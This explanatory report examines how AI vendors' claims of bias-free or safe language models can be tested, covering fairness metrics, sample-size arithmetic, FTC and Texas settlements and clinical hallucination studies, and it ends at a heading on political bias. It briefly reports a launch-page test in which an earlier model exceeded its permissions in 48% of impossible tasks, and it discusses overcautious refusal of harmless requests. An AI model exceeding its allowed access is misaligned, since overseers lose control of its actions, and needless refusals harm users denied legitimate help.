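# Fairness and safety claims in the marketing of large language models, and how outsiders can check them

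## What vendors claim about bias and safety, and what makes a claim testable

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, IBM and xAI all build these models and sell them both as finished products, like the chatbot ChatGPT, and as components that other firms put into their own software. A recruiter or a hospital may therefore be using one under a different brand name. Any company that sells these models, alone or inside other software, is a vendor.

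Buyers worry that a model will treat some people worse than others, or will tell someone something dangerous. Vendors address both worries with marketing phrases such as "bias-free" and "99.1% safe". US law requires sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before making it (lawyers call this substantiation), but sales pages often show only the claim.

The terms "bias" and "safe" are imprecise. The UK government guide *LLM Bias* defines bias as the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives or outcomes, and distinguishes two harms it can cause. Representational harm lies in how a model portrays people, as when it assumes that doctors are men and nurses are women. Allocational harm arises when a model influences who gets a job, a loan or medical care. "Safe" is even less precise, since it can mean that a model refuses to help a burglar or that it gives a doctor correct advice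 about a drug.

### Five forms of claim

X0PA AI, which sells recruitment software, says on its website that it automates hiring with "explainable, bias-free AI". No amount of testing could prove such an absolute claim, though a single unfair score would refute it if people could agree on what counts as unfair. The company describes some relevant features, including a checker for biased wording in job advertisements and an option to hide candidates' names and faces during assessments. It gives no measurement of bias in the scores its software assigns to candidates, although one of its three scoring models uses a language model to match CVs to a recruiter's criteria. *LLM Bias* describes bias in language models as fundamentally unavoidable because they learn from human writing. If that is right, no product that uses a language model is literally "bias-free". X0PA AI also offers customers a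 tool, the *Bias Detection in Hiring Calculator*, that calculates one of the standard fairness measures, so the company could make a more precise claim.

A comparative claim is easier to test when it names the models compared and the measure used. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a research post rather than a sales page, reported that the company's GPT-5 models reduced political bias by about 30% compared with earlier ones. OpenAI named the older models and scored every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction is relative, though. The older models' worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138, and 30% of those is about 0.03 or 0.04. On its *Granite trust, safety and security* page, IBM describes its Granite models as "outperforming similar models across core safety benchmarks", but that wording doesn't identify the models or the benchmarks. xAI goes further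 in *Grok API*, its listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, where it calls Grok "the most truth-seeking large language model in the world" without naming any rival or scale.

Prevalence claims concern how often something happens in real use. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people send politically slanted queries. If, for illustration, one response in a hundred touched on politics and all the bias were in those responses, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed bias.

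The "up to" claim is similar to the prevalence claim. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* page advertises a filter that helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. A measured rate of 60%, or 20%, would not contradict that claim. AWS also doesn't name a test set on the page.

In a process claim, the vendor describes its effort. When OpenAI (2026) launched its healthcare products in January, it said that more than 260 licensed physicians across 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that physicians had led several rounds of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This work may well have improved the product, but the statement would be equally true if the physicians had disliked most of what they read, so it cannot substitute for a result.

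Certificate claims rely on the authority of a third party. IBM holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. On its trust page, IBM correctly states that the certificate covers the management system for Granite. The product page, IBM's *Granite*, shortens this to "ISO certified" with a footnote mark, right after two phrases about the licence and the digital signature, which do describe the models themselves. A hurried buyer will probably conclude that somebody has certified the model's answers.

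Some sales pages contain no measured claims about bias. One is Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* page, where the company promises controls over access, data retention and auditing. A customer can check most of these promises by using the controls.

### What an outsider has to know before testing

To be testable, a claim must first name a property that two people would independently recognise in the same answer. "Biased" is too vague for this, but "invites fewer women than men with the same CV to interview" is specific enough.

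The vendor also has to say which prompts or users the claim covers. OpenAI's political test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, mostly for US English, and excluded answers that draw on web search. Finding slanted answers in Hindi with search switched on would be useful, but it would not refute the 30% figure. The vendor also has to name the exact product and version, and give the same details for anything it compares that product with. It has to say who or what judged the answers and by which written criteria, because the scoring rule matters as much as the questions. Finally, it should say how many answers it scored and how much the result could have changed by chance alone.

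Few sales pages could carry all this, and they needn't. A link to a technical report would do.

### Measuring unequal treatment

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a model to sort 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, into "invite" and "reject". The example assumes that someone knows which applicants could do the job, though testers seldom have this information.

| | Group A | Group B |
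|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 60 | 40 |
| Able, and invited | 54 | 36 |
| Unable, but invited | 6 | 9 |
| All invited | 60 | 45 |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups' selection rates:

gap = 60/100 − 45/100 = 0.15

Where a model gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the tester subtracts one average score from the other. The *impact ratio* divides one group's selection rate by that of the most often selected group:

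impact ratio = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The model falls short of 80%, a familiar threshold for this ratio. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites the same threshold as the sort of rule its authors decline to set for general-purpose models. They argue that nobody can choose a sensible threshold before knowing what the model will be used for.

The *difference in error rates*, by contrast, is zero, so the model is perfectly fair by this measure. Among able applicants, it wrongly rejected 6 of 60 in group A and 4 of 40 in group B, which is 10% in both. Among applicants who could not do the job, it wrongly invited 6 of 40 in group A and 9 of 60 in group B, which is 15% in both.

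The conflict is a matter of algebra. Write *q* for the share of a group that is able, *t* for the share of able applicants the model invites, and *f* for the share of unable applicants it invites. The selection rate is then

s = t·q + f·(1 − q)

and if *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, subtracting one rate from the other leaves

s(A) − s(B) = (t − f) × (q(A) − q(B)) = (0.90 − 0.15) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.15

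The gap disappears only if both groups contain the same share of able applicants, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model cannot tell able from unable. The employer could close the gap by inviting 15 more people from group B, but only four able applicants from that group are left, so at least 11 of the 15 would be unable. The share of unable applicants in group B who are invited would then rise from 15% to at least 33%.

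A vendor can therefore choose the measure on which its product looks good and report it truthfully. Whether parity or equal error rates deserve more weight depends largely on how applicants were labelled "able". If the labels come from prejudiced managers' ratings, equal error rates reproduce the prejudice, and parity is the better check. If the labels are sound, a parity gap may reflect who applied. *LLM Bias* notes that such measures often conflict, and advises organisations to record which compromise they accepted and who approved it.

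### Why refusing more can look like safety

The basic safety measure is the *harmful response rate*, the number of answers that break a stated standard divided by the number of prompts in a fixed set. The *refusal rate* is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. It needs to be measured separately for harmful and harmless requests, because refusing is correct for the first kind and a fault for the second.

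Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones. Model C gives harmful answers to 10 of the harmful requests (5%) and refuses 16 of the harmless ones (2%). Model D gives harmful answers to only 2 (1%) but refuses 200 harmless requests (25%). Model D's vendor could truthfully advertise "80% fewer harmful answers" without mentioning the refusals. A program that refused every request would give no harmful answers at all. In medicine, a refusal may itself cause harm, for example when a nurse asks about the largest safe dose of a painkiller.

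Any claim about harmful answers should therefore include the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Anthropic published a related figure when it launched its model Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting harmful and harmless requests together.

### Pairs of prompts and machine graders

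Testers often look for unequal treatment with a *paired-prompt test*, in which they send two requests that differ in one feature, such as an applicant's name, and compare the answers. Since everything else is the same, a consistent difference must come from that feature. But language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently, so testers have to repeat each pair, or use many pairs, to tell whether a difference is consistent.

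*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a system that writes such questions automatically, then rewrites them to search for areas where bias is more likely. Some versions name the attribute, while others only hint at it through cues such as a first name, which is closer to how people write to chatbots. But a first name can suggest age and social class as well as sex or ethnicity. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023) found that changing a few words while keeping a similar meaning can change the measured bias, and warned that someone acting in bad faith could build a shallow benchmark that a biased model would pass.

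A test of this kind produces more answers than people can read, so testers use an *LLM grader*, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking as the grader in its political test, and it was also one of the models tested. Anthropic also uses its own models to grade Claude's answers in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*.

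Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* offers some evidence of how much the choice of grader matters. The company had used Claude to grade several models for political even-handedness, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade the responses to 250 of the prompts as a second opinion. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. When staff read the answers, they found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed although one sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. The graders had applied different standards of even-handedness, which was enough to change a competitor's score even though neither grader was faulty. A vendor that relies on a machine grader should publish the grader's name, its instructions, and how often it agrees with human readers.

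### The model and the product

Most outside testers have *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. That is enough to run paired prompts and measure all the rates above, though some questions require more access.

A more common mistake is to test something other than the product ordinary people use. The easiest way to send thousands of prompts is through a programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software talk to the model directly. Ordinary users get a finished product, to which the vendor may have added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words), content filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. According to xAI's AWS Marketplace listing, the same models power its API and its consumer apps. Even if they do, the API and the apps can give different answers.

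Anthropic's recent releases show that safety results can depend on which product is tested. The *Claude Fable 5* system card (June 2026), Anthropic's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, says that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. A business that uses the model through the programming interface and writes its own system prompt does not automatically get that fix. Anthropic also explained at launch that queries to Fable 5 on certain topics go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the answers a tester collects from "Fable 5" may come from Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards.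 In the areas where those safeguards apply, a buyer can infer little about one product from a safety figure for the other.

Memory also makes a product harder to test. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated tests, in which every conversation starts from nothing, can miss harms that emerge only as a product adapts to one person. To find those harms, testers have to work with real users over time.

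### How many answers are enough

A test covers a sample, and the claim is about everything the product will write. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent answers, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they worked out this way would contain the true rate.

OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a margin of 0.28 percentage points, or an interval from 98.8% to 99.4%. That interval is narrow, but it would be wider if several physicians rated the same response, because there would be fewer separate responses than ratings. With three ratings for each response and complete agreement among the raters,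 the effective sample would be about 1,450 and the margin nearly half a point. The average could also hide a problem in one clinical use. The test covered 27 uses, or about 160 ratings each if OpenAI divided them evenly, and about 39 ratings in all were something other than "safe". Those 39 could be scattered across all the uses or, in the worst case, all belong to medication review, where they would make up nearly a quarter of the ratings.

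Comparing two rates requires larger samples than estimating one, because both rates have sampling error. The margin for a difference is 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ). For the invented employer, with 100 applicants in each group, the parity gap of 15 points has a margin of almost 14, so a reporter who found that gap would have grounds for suspicion but little more.

The first formula breaks down when a test finds no failures at all, since *p* = 0 gives a margin of zero, as if the tester were certain. The right reasoning starts from the other end. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

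p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So 300 clean answers are still compatible with a true failure rate of 1%. At a million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 failures daily.

The rule is useful for reading announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. By the rule, fifty trials without a failure would be enough to show an improvement on 48%, but the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the general point in its change log, which cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability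 across settings". Supporting the claim that fewer than one ChatGPT response in 10,000 shows political bias would take a sample of about 30,000 responses, even if none of them were biased. OpenAI did not publish its sample size. At rates that low, the grader's mistakes also start to matter, because a grader that overlooks half of the biased answers will halve the reported rate.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the prompts differ from what users ask. The interval covers only the random variation from sampling one pool of prompts, and a model can do well on that pool but badly in actual use. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* argues that a benchmark that finds no bias is probably a limited benchmark.

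### A vague claim, rewritten

IBM's phrase about outperforming similar models on core safety benchmarks could become something like this, with invented results:

> In tests on 2 November 2026, Granite 4.2 (size stated, no separate guardrail model) gave harmful answers to 42 of 2,000 harmful requests from a published set, or 2.1% (95% interval 1.5% to 2.7%). Under the same conditions, Model X, version Y, gave harmful answers to 68, or 3.4% (2.6% to 4.2%). Two people scored every answer against a published standard. Granite refused 30 of 1,000 harmless requests and Model X refused 28.

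The intervals for the two models overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between them runs from 0.3 to 2.3 points and excludes zero. Anyone with access to both models could repeat the test in a few days and might prove the vendor wrong. The new version covers only two models and one kind of request. The old version is much broader, which may be one reason marketing departments prefer it.

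### What the developers' own tests have covered

Much of the published evidence behind claims like these comes from *self-audits*, evaluations that a vendor designs and runs on its own product. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten self-audits: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. They found 23 separate tests related to social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks.

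The tests fall into six groups. Those in the largest group check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and those in the second largest check whether it produces toxic language. Others ask multiple-choice questions designed to catch stereotypes, or have the model write about a particular ethnic or religious group. One Google evaluation checked whether translations got people's gender right. Anthropic asked its models for yes-or-no decisions in imagined cases, some far from daily life, such as judging a figure skating competition.

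Of the 23 evaluations, 17 to varying extents assume a hostile user, set out to provoke a biased reply, or start from openly harmful material such as hate speech. Shieh and Monroe-White say these evaluations "see red", and object that most people who suffer from a model's bias have done nothing to provoke it. They cite outside research in which a model wrote résumés giving women less work experience than men, and another study in which stories about a star student helping a struggling one cast John as the star and Maria, newly arrived from Mexico, as the one who struggles. A toxicity filter would not flag any one of these stories, and the pattern shows only when someone reads hundreds of them.

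They also object that companies audit their models using data labeled, scored or written by other companies' AI tools. Anthropic's audit relied on a dataset with labels from an OpenAI moderation tool, OpenAI's on one with scores from a Google tool, and Meta's on test sentences that OpenAI's GPT-3 had written. Blind spots in one company's product can therefore pass unnoticed into another's audit. They argue that this practice also strips away social context, and cite a study in which automated moderation censored people's non-toxic accounts of racial discrimination.

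The figure of 17 needs some care because the definition behind it is broad. It counts tests that try to elicit bias with an ordinary question alongside tests in which the tester poses as a would-be burglar. The authors do not identify the evaluations they included, so readers cannot check the count. Some of the outside studies they present as better practice are their own. A developer would also be negligent to ignore hostile users, who do exist. The narrower finding, that these audits seldom tested the everyday writing tasks for which the companies were selling the models, is harder to dispute.

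System cards have since come to cover more topics. The safeguards chapter of a June 2026 Anthropic card lists tests on both harmless and harmful requests, conversations over several turns, child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Several of these tests concern vulnerable users who mean no harm, which answers part of the criticism. The company's newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, according to the walk-through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

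The change is smaller for bias. The June card has three headings under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Only the benchmark deals with stereotypes about social groups. It is a multiple-choice test from 2022 that Shieh and Monroe-White had already found in the older audits. In one example, the model must say which of two pupils is bad at maths when the text gives no clue, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. None of the chapter's headings mentions résumés, recommendation letters or stories.

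## Two settled cases: "zero bias" and a very low hallucination rate

In the United States, a vendor that calls its product unbiased or accurate is subject to advertising law, most of which is decades older than language models. Two settlements from 2024 show how regulators apply this law. One concerned a claim of "zero gender or racial bias", and the other concerned a claimed error rate so low that few companies could have measured it.

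### Deception, substantiation and puffery

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive practices in commerce. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the decision to buy, even if the seller did not intend to mislead.

Sellers must also substantiate their claims. A factual claim implies that the seller has evidence for it, so a seller with none has misled the buyer even if the claim later turns out to be true. The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024), a guidance note for businesses, applies this to AI. A company that calls its tool accurate and bias-free needs proof when it makes the claim, and "testing after the fact isn't enough".

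Sellers are still allowed to use puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to take as a statement of fact, such as "the friendliest assistant you'll ever meet." An error rate isn't puffery, and neither is a ranking on something people measure. xAI's description of Grok as the most truth-seeking language model in the world is harder to classify, because it sounds like a boast but people do test models for truthfulness.

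The FTC often settles such cases with a consent order. It issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" a company has broken the law, and the company accepts restrictions on its future conduct without admitting the allegations. No court examines the evidence, so a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations are true. Once final, the order has the force of law for that company, and in December 2024 the FTC put the maximum penalty at $51,744 for each violation.

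### IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision Technologies, of San Jose, California, sells face recognition software that other companies build into their products, including a home security system that residents open with a face scan. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website at some point between late 2018 and early 2024, and credited this to training on millions of faces from around the world. It also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, and it claimed that no photo or video could fool the software.

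The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claims about bias or accuracy. The company had tested whether photos and videos could fool its system, but not well enough to justify an unqualified promise that they couldn't, and it had not compared the results across demographic groups. The "millions of faces" were images of about 100,000 people, plus variants that IntelliVision generated from those images.

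Independent evidence existed because IntelliVision had submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests face recognition software and publishes the results. NIST counts false matches, in which the software mistakes a stranger for the registered person, and false non-matches, in which it fails to recognise the registered person. NIST had found that many vendors' algorithms produce more false matches for women than for men, and more for East Asian, West African and East African faces than for Eastern European faces.

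IntelliVision's error rates also differed by sex and region of birth, though the complaint doesn't give the size of the gaps. Ranked by false non-matches, its algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of 19 December 2023. Its claim of "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" might have passed for puffery in an industry without public rankings, but anyone could check it against NIST's.

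The FTC charged that IntelliVision's claims about accuracy and the millions of faces were false or misleading. It charged that the bias claims were either false or misleading, or that IntelliVision had not substantiated them when it made them. Because lack of substantiation was enough for the bias charge, the FTC did not have to establish how biased the software was. A vendor can therefore face such a charge before any outsider has tested its product.

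The order binds only IntelliVision, and only when it sells face recognition. But the FTC relied on the general ban on deception, which applies equally to claims about a language model that sorts job applications. Samuel Levine, then director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said at the announcement that companies "shouldn't be touting bias-free artificial intelligence systems" unless they can back the claims up. A recruitment vendor that promises "bias-free AI" is making nearly the same claim as IntelliVision, and the FTC could ask it for the same proof.

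### What the order requires

The FTC voted 5 to 0 to make the order final in January 2025. The *Decision and Order* imposes no fine, but it forbids IntelliVision to misrepresent the software's accuracy, its resistance to photos and videos, or how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also forbids any claim about accuracy or lack of bias unless the company already has "competent and reliable testing" to support it. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated that testing objectively, using professional expertise and methods that experts generally accept as accurate.

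IntelliVision must record the dates, methods and results of every test, how many images and how many different people the test included, and any technique it used to alter the images. The requirement to count different people looks like a response to the 100,000 faces. The company must also record anything that contradicts the results, which makes it harder to run several tests and keep only the best result. FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance, and the order is due to last 20 years.

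The order doesn't require IntelliVision to publish its tests. The FTC can demand them, but buyers and researchers can't. The order's wording about methods that experts accept would also be harder to apply to a language model. Face recognition has a widely used public test, run by NIST, but researchers still disagree about how to measure bias in the text that models write.

### Ferguson's argument about the word "bias"

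Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, voted for the charge about bias but did not want it to settle what "bias" means. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) worried that people would take the FTC to mean that software is unbiased only if its error rates are equal across race and sex. He called the definition of bias "open to philosophical and political dispute". Other definitions might depend on what the developers intended, how carefully they worked, or whether a disparity reflects something real that they could not remove at reasonable cost.

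IntelliVision had not said which definition it was using, so Ferguson argued that it had to substantiate every reasonable reading of its claim, including equal error rates. He relied on two FTC policy statements from 1984. One makes a seller liable when a claim has several meanings for reasonable consumers and one of them is false. Under the other, the FTC expects firms to have evidence for reasonable interpretations they didn't intend.

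Here are three readings of "zero bias" for face recognition, based on the definitions Ferguson mentions, with a test that could support each one.

| Reading | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The software makes each kind of error equally often for every group | Run it at the same settings on photos of known people from each group, and compare both error rates | The product and a large set of labelled photos |
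| The developers meant no group any disadvantage and took care to avoid one | Examine the training data, the design decisions and what the company did about any gaps it found | The company's internal records |
| Any gap that remains is one that no developer could reasonably remove | Photograph every group with the same cameras and lighting, measure the remaining gap, and compare it with the best rival products | Controlled photo sessions, rival products and a judgement about cost |

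An outsider who has only the product can run the first test but not the second. The first is also probably what most buyers of a home security system have in mind, since the developers' good intentions do little for someone the system fails to recognise at their own front door.

Ferguson's rule can be hard for vendors of hiring software to meet. An employer could reasonably take "bias-free" to mean that the software invites equal shares of men and women, or that it makes mistakes equally often about both. The example of the invented employer showed that a useful model can seldom satisfy both readings, so a vendor that leaves the word undefined may have to prove something impossible. It can avoid this by naming the measure it means, such as "equal false rejection rates for men and women."

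Ferguson spoke for himself, not the whole Commission. Because the case settled, no judge decided which readings were reasonable. A vendor could argue that professional buyers don't take "zero" literally.

### The FTC since the IntelliVision order

President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025, and the agency kept bringing cases over claims about what AI products can do. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose writing at 53%. The settlement, like IntelliVision's, barred the company from making accuracy claims without evidence.

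In December 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. This came after a White House plan published that July told the agency to review past orders that might unduly burden AI development. The FTC had objected to what customers could do with the tool and had not accused Rytr of exaggerating how well it worked, so the reversal has little bearing on companies' duty to substantiate their claims.

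### Pieces Technologies and "<1 per 100,000"

States enforce their own consumer protection laws, and state attorneys general brought the 2026 suits against OpenAI for calling ChatGPT safe. An earlier state case concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose language-model product summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The main worry with such a product is hallucination, where the model states something the patient's record doesn't support.

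The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced the agreement in September 2024. His office quoted Pieces' advertised "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000" and said at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. State investigators found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports a second advertised figure, a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number as a percentage.

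Pieces agreed to disclose truthfully how accurate its products are and to ensure that hospital staff understand how much to rely on them. According to Fierce Healthcare, it must also explain more clearly how it describes its tools' performance, and tell customers how the products could lead to harm. The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise to the state that works much like a consent order. It includes no financial penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, as the National Law Review notes.

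In the agreement, Pieces denies any wrongdoing and maintains that it represented its hallucination rate accurately. The company also disputed the state's announcement in a statement carried by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). It said that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products, and that the dispute was only about how it reported hallucination rates on a severity scale, which it had spent several years building because the industry had no common one. The agreement expires after five years, and Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

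The state's announcement gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell how much higher than advertised investigators thought the true rate was. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the product than the IntelliVision complaint, which could cite NIST's public results. It is still useful evidence about the claim, because Pieces had to agree to explain it.

In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. That rate is a hundred times the one the state later quoted. The announcement's first lines give it as "<.001" with no percentage sign, which a reader could mistake for .001%, or 1 in 100,000. The match with the state's figure may be a coincidence, since the company also said that its error rate was improving rapidly.

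The difference matters because hospitals use the product at a large scale. By September 2025, when Pieces joined Smarter Technologies, its software had produced more than 10 million clinical documents, according to Business Wire. Across 10 million documents, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 severe errors, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100.

### Reviewing 300,000 summaries

By the 3/n rule, supporting "fewer than one severe error per 100,000" with 95% confidence takes about

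n = 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

reviewed summaries without a single severe error. If the reviewers find one, the number they need rises to about 474,000. At five minutes per summary, 300,000 reviews take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. The 2023 figure of 1 in 1,000 would need only 3,000 clean reviews, which a hospital group could manage.

Pieces had plenty of summaries to review, since it had generated more than a million by August 2023. But these covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each, and a mistake in one summary may well recur in the same patient's next one. So 300,000 of these summaries provide less evidence than 300,000 independent ones would.

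If reviewers overlook half of the severe errors, the number of clean reviews has to double to 600,000. In the company's announcement, a doctor at one customer hospital cited the low percentage of clinician edits as reassuring. Edits are a poor substitute for a proper review, though, because a busy doctor who doesn't notice an error won't correct it. The chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in the same announcement that Pieces was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries. Supporting that figure would take 3 million clean reviews, about three times the number of summaries the company had then produced.

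### How the definition of "severe" moves the figure

This arithmetic depends on people agreeing about which errors are severe. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary that wrongly mentions vomiting. The mistake could lead to the wrong care if the summary says that the patient vomited, but it probably won't matter if the summary says that the patient's wife did.

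Vendors differ on which hallucinations count as serious. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the medical software vendor Tortus, classifies a hallucination as "major" if, left uncorrected, it *could* change the patient's diagnosis or management. Abridge, another vendor, asks whether most clinicians would agree that the error would *most likely* harm care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. A company could also count only errors that the doctor missed and that reached a patient.

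In an invented example, 100,000 summaries contain 650 errors that could affect care. Most clinicians agree that 65 of these probably would, and doctors catch 64 of the 65 in time. The product's severe error rate is then 650, 65 or 1 per 100,000, depending on the definition. Each figure is accurate under its definition, but a hospital that sees only the last one may decide that its doctors can stop checking the summaries, even though the figure is that low only because doctors caught the other 64 errors.

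The Tortus paper has enough detail to show the effect with real data. It reports 18 experiments. In each, a language model wrote notes on 25 mock consultations with a family doctor. Two clinicians checked every sentence of the 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

| What counts as an error | Errors found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination, per sentence | 191 in 12,999 sentences | 1.47% |
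| Major hallucination, per sentence | 84 in 12,999 sentences | 0.65% |
| Major hallucination, per note | 84 in 450 notes | 0.19 per note |
| Major omission, per note | 286 in 450 notes | 0.64 per note |

Dividing by sentences instead of notes makes the rate of major hallucinations almost 30 times smaller. A "hallucination rate" also excludes omissions, and the model left out important facts more than three times as often as it invented them. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 between two experiments with differently worded prompts, but there were 25 when the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note. These results show that a rate can become out of date when a vendor changes the prompt. They cannot show whether Pieces's figure was right, because they come from another vendor's tests of its own system, including versions it rejected.

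### Error rates in hospital use

Researchers at Stanford tried a tool called MedAgentBrief on real patients for ten weeks in 2025. It drafted summaries of hospital stays for 11 doctors, who could use or ignore them. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* reports that the tool generated 1,274 summaries for 384 hospital discharges. Doctors gave feedback on 100 of the summaries, reporting omissions in 25% of those, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

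The doctors also rated how much harm each summary could do if nobody edited it. According to *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the same pilot, they saw no potential for harm in 88 summaries, potential for mild harm in 11, and likely moderate harm in one. The university's news story gives the number with potential for mild harm as 21, which would bring the total to 110 instead of 100.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summary with the worst rating. The summary correctly said that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drugs as a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, which lowered the rate of moderate harm from 1% to zero without any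 change to the text. Zero cases in 100 summaries is still compatible with a true rate of 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000.

In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) studied ChatEHR, another Stanford tool, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. They broke 719 of its summaries into single factual statements and compared each one with the record. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations, defined as statements with no support in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which the record contradicts. Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. They found more errors than doctors reported for MedAgentBrief, probably partly because they checked every statement instead of asking busy doctors what they noticed. The tools and tasks also differ, so the results don't show that ChatEHR is worse.

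Under those definitions, a vendor that advertised only its hallucination rate would leave out more than two-thirds of the unsupported statements, including some dangerous ones. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe". The paper calls this a hallucination, but Shah and colleagues would count it as an inaccuracy because the record contradicts it.

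Doctors also make mistakes in their notes. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions in the average note written by a human. In 2023, Pieces compared its own rate of less than 0.1% with studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. If such a product wrote better notes than doctors do, that would be a good reason to buy it. To show this, a vendor would need to have the same reviewers score both kinds of note on the same severity scale, without knowing which ones the software had written.

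## Claims of political neutrality by OpenAI and Anthropic

Reviewers can check a medical summary for hallucinations by comparing it with the patient's record, but they have no such record for political neutrality. People who disagree about immigration will often disagree about which answers on immigration are neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless each published a test of political bias in autumn 2025, a few months after an executive order directed US agencies to avoid politically biased models. OpenAI looked for biased behaviour in single answers, while Anthropic checked whether a model helps people on opposite sides equally well.

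### OpenAI's five slants and five behaviours

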